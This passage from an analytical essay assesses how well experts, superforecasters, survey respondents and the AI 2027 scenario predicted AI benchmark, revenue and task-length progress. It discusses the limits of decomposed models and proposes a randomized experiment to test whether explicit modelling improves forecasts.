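Much the same advances in language models led to all four results, so the four forecasting errors aren't independent. But both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

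The experts may have done better on AI without having better models, since someone who always expects their own field to move quickly will look well informed whenever it does. Domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters said 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

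Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend algorithm.

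Extending a trend is one of the simplest explicit models, so this result gives some support for using models. It gives less support for the judgement that people add to them, even though these participants had studied the questions, argued about them and competed for rewards.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risk. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

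### Forecasts for one year ahead

Forecasters do better when they predict only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, made predictions for the end of 2025. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than ESPAI's respondents did.

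| | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
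| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting scores come from the original survey. Some respondents answered after OpenAI had reported higher scores for its o3 model, 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath.

Of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, the most accurate group on RE-Bench relied more on past rates of improvement. They forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the actual score was 1.13. People who forecast below 0.9 mostly gave no substantial reason, and one called his figure a naive guess. People who forecast above 1.2 argued that companies would train their systems for such tasks. Some forecasts exceeded 1.82, the highest average score the seven tasks allow, so those forecasters evidently hadn't checked their figures against the survey's background information.

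Sound arguments could still produce an inaccurate forecast. On SWE-bench, respondents argued that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were working hard to raise their scores, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were broadly right, but the forecast was still seven points too high.

Forecasts that extended past trends were far too low on revenue. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. They also started from an out-of-date figure, but even tripling the correct $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Trend-based models forecast poorly when the trend changes, and people with short timelines say that the trend in AI research will steepen.

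Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So a year of fairly good data hardly helped to decide between the two timelines. One reason is that a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think HLMI is decades away, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

### Fifteen coding problems

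LEAP's experts were much less successful with a difficult coding benchmark. In late 2025 they forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected to take five years.

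A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four leading models at the time of the question had each solved one. Those four had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The question also counts the best score by any model, so one lucky result can settle it regardless of how the other models score. The forecast was too low, but by less than this result suggests.

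Forecasts of task length make a better comparison, because LEAP's experts and AI 2027 both predict the length of software task that AI will complete with 80% success at the end of 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert said 3.4 hours. According to the AI Futures Project, the model behind AI 2027 gives about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, when run at the scenario's speed.

If task length doubles every four months from the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May, it will be about 12 hours at the end of the year. That would be nearly four times the experts' forecast and a tenth of the model's. The model's forecast would be less accurate, though the modellers made it a year earlier, with less information.

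The experts' forecast looks too low for METR's tasks but may not be too low for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The agents still failed more than half the time, on tasks far shorter than 12 hours. Naam bases his criticism of METR's chart on similar data.

### AI 2027 against events

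AI 2027 offers many more predictions to check than a survey does, because its authors described the world every few months and attached numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated for each number how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A figure of 100% would mean that events were exactly on schedule. The group has revised the grade several times:

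| Published | Speed compared with AI 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | Predictions for 2025, averaged by category |
| July 2026 | About 75% | Preliminary update |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | Newer predictions, with several ways of averaging |
| November 2026 | AI's speed-up of AI research five months *ahead* | METR's report on Anthropic |

The February figure depended on how the authors averaged the predictions. If they had counted each one equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities.

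Their worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench, where they forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. They did well on revenue, forecasting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. On task length, their accuracy depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was slightly ahead of a central run of their 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as shown on the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

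In August, Lifland and colleagues dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from their grading. This is reasonable for measuring the current pace, since a slow summer in 2025 is weak evidence about 2026, but less reasonable for judging the original forecast, because it leaves out the SWE-bench miss. They did admit that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI.

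The authors graded themselves and chose what to grade. There is little sign that they were generous on the individual scores. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), put the August 2025 score on SWE-bench at 80%, above the 74.5% the authors used. Companies often report several scores for the same model under different conditions, which may explain the difference. An independent grader should still choose the measures before seeing the results.

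An outsider has similarly graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The grader also wrote down in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to protect a favourite forecast later.

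The November entry in the table shows how quickly such grades can change. In August, AI's contribution to research speed was well behind the scenario and behind most of the other measures. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was ahead of the scenario, based on one very uncertain METR estimate.

The speed of progress also predicts a date only if progress follows the course the scenario describes. The authors calculate that progress at 75% of the scenario's speed would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates assume that AI will go through the same stages, only more slowly. Progress that levels off in 2028 could look much the same up to 2026, so matching the early part of the scenario is only weak evidence for the dramatic later part.

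### When parts help and when they hurt

Most of these models break a forecast into parts, which helps a forecaster only if she knows the parts better than the whole. Suppose her direct guesses of how much useful computing power AI developers will have in ten years are typically wrong by a factor of 10. She could instead estimate spending, computing power per dollar and software efficiency, and multiply the three.

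| Typical error in each part | Error in the total if the mistakes are unrelated | Error if all three go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | Factor of 3.3 | Factor of 8 |
| Factor of 5 | Factor of 16 | Factor of 125 |

When a forecaster breaks a question into parts, some of her errors cancel out if they are unrelated. If her estimate for each part is off by a factor of 2, she does better than by guessing the whole answer, even in the worst case. If each estimate is off by a factor of 5, her answer looks more scientific than a guess but is typically less accurate.

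One wrong assumption caused most of the error in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% a year multiplies it by 243. That assumption alone therefore left the total about 65 times too low. A few smaller mistakes went in the same direction.

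Cotra based her estimate mainly on progress on one image-recognition task, and said this was the part she was least sure of. Because she wrote it down, critics could find the mistake and she could correct it. A colleague who said only "2050" would have been just as wrong, but would have had no stated assumption to correct. An explicit model can therefore improve later forecasts even when the first one fails, provided its author checks the model's parts against events.

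Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too low. A sceptic might list five things that have to happen before AGI arrives, give each an 80% chance by 2035, and multiply to get 33%. That is correct only if the five are independent. If the same advance would deliver most of them, the chance that all five happen could be as high as 80%. People who want a late date can also keep adding reasonable-sounding steps, which lowers the result further.

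Writing longer explanations doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. Murphy and colleagues report that 47% of superforecasters' explanations in LEAP were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. Yet superforecasters' AI forecasts had been less accurate than experts' in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters probably wrote more carefully but knew the field less well.

### A fair comparison

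None of these records shows how reasoning from a model affects accuracy, because the people being compared also differ in other ways. AI 2027 comes from people who follow AI full time, several of whom had short timelines before they built a model. The AI Digest's respondents chose to take a survey about rapid AI progress. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers who may never have looked at a coding benchmark.

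They also made their forecasts at different times, and a few weeks can matter a great deal. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the AI Digest's respondents by whether they answered before or after OpenAI announced o3's results. The earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was below 24%, a score that o3 had reached before 2025 began. The later group, which had seen one more result, gave much higher forecasts, but nothing suggests that they were reasoning any better.

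An experiment could remove these differences by randomly assigning AI researchers to three groups. The first would forecast straight away. Before forecasting, the second would describe what drives progress, what the main obstacle is and which feats they are sure AI won't manage within two years. The third would spend the same amount of time reading background material, to show whether any improvement in the second group came just from thinking for longer. All three would forecast the same 30 or so events that will be settled within two years, along with a date for HLMI.

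The experiment would need about 250 people in each of its three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, assuming people's average Brier scores are around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 2023 ESPAI had more than three times as many respondents as all three groups combined. The researchers would have to include everyone they assigned in the analysis, even those who dropped out. Busy or uninterested people would be more likely to abandon the longer questionnaire, so those who finished it would be keener than the group originally assigned to it.

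Adding participants can't correct for an unusual year, though. Suppose describing a model merely makes people more bullish, adding ten percentage points to every forecast. The group that described a model would then score better if AI progressed quickly and worse if it progressed slowly, without having reasoned any better. The organisers would therefore need to run several rounds in different years, and include both questions where fast progress makes "yes" more likely and questions where it makes "yes" less likely.

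They could also separate sincerity from accuracy by having a random half of each group answer under their own names and the other half anonymously. If describing a model changes only the named answers, it is mainly making people more candid. If it changes the named and anonymous answers by the same amount, it is probably changing what people think.

The HLMI dates would take decades to score, but the researchers could test now whether describing a model narrows the gap between answers about every task and answers about every job. They could ask half of each group about tasks and the other half about jobs, as AI Impacts does. A narrower gap would suggest that much of the 69-year difference came from people who had not yet thought about how automating every task would lead to automating every job, though it wouldn't show that either date was right.
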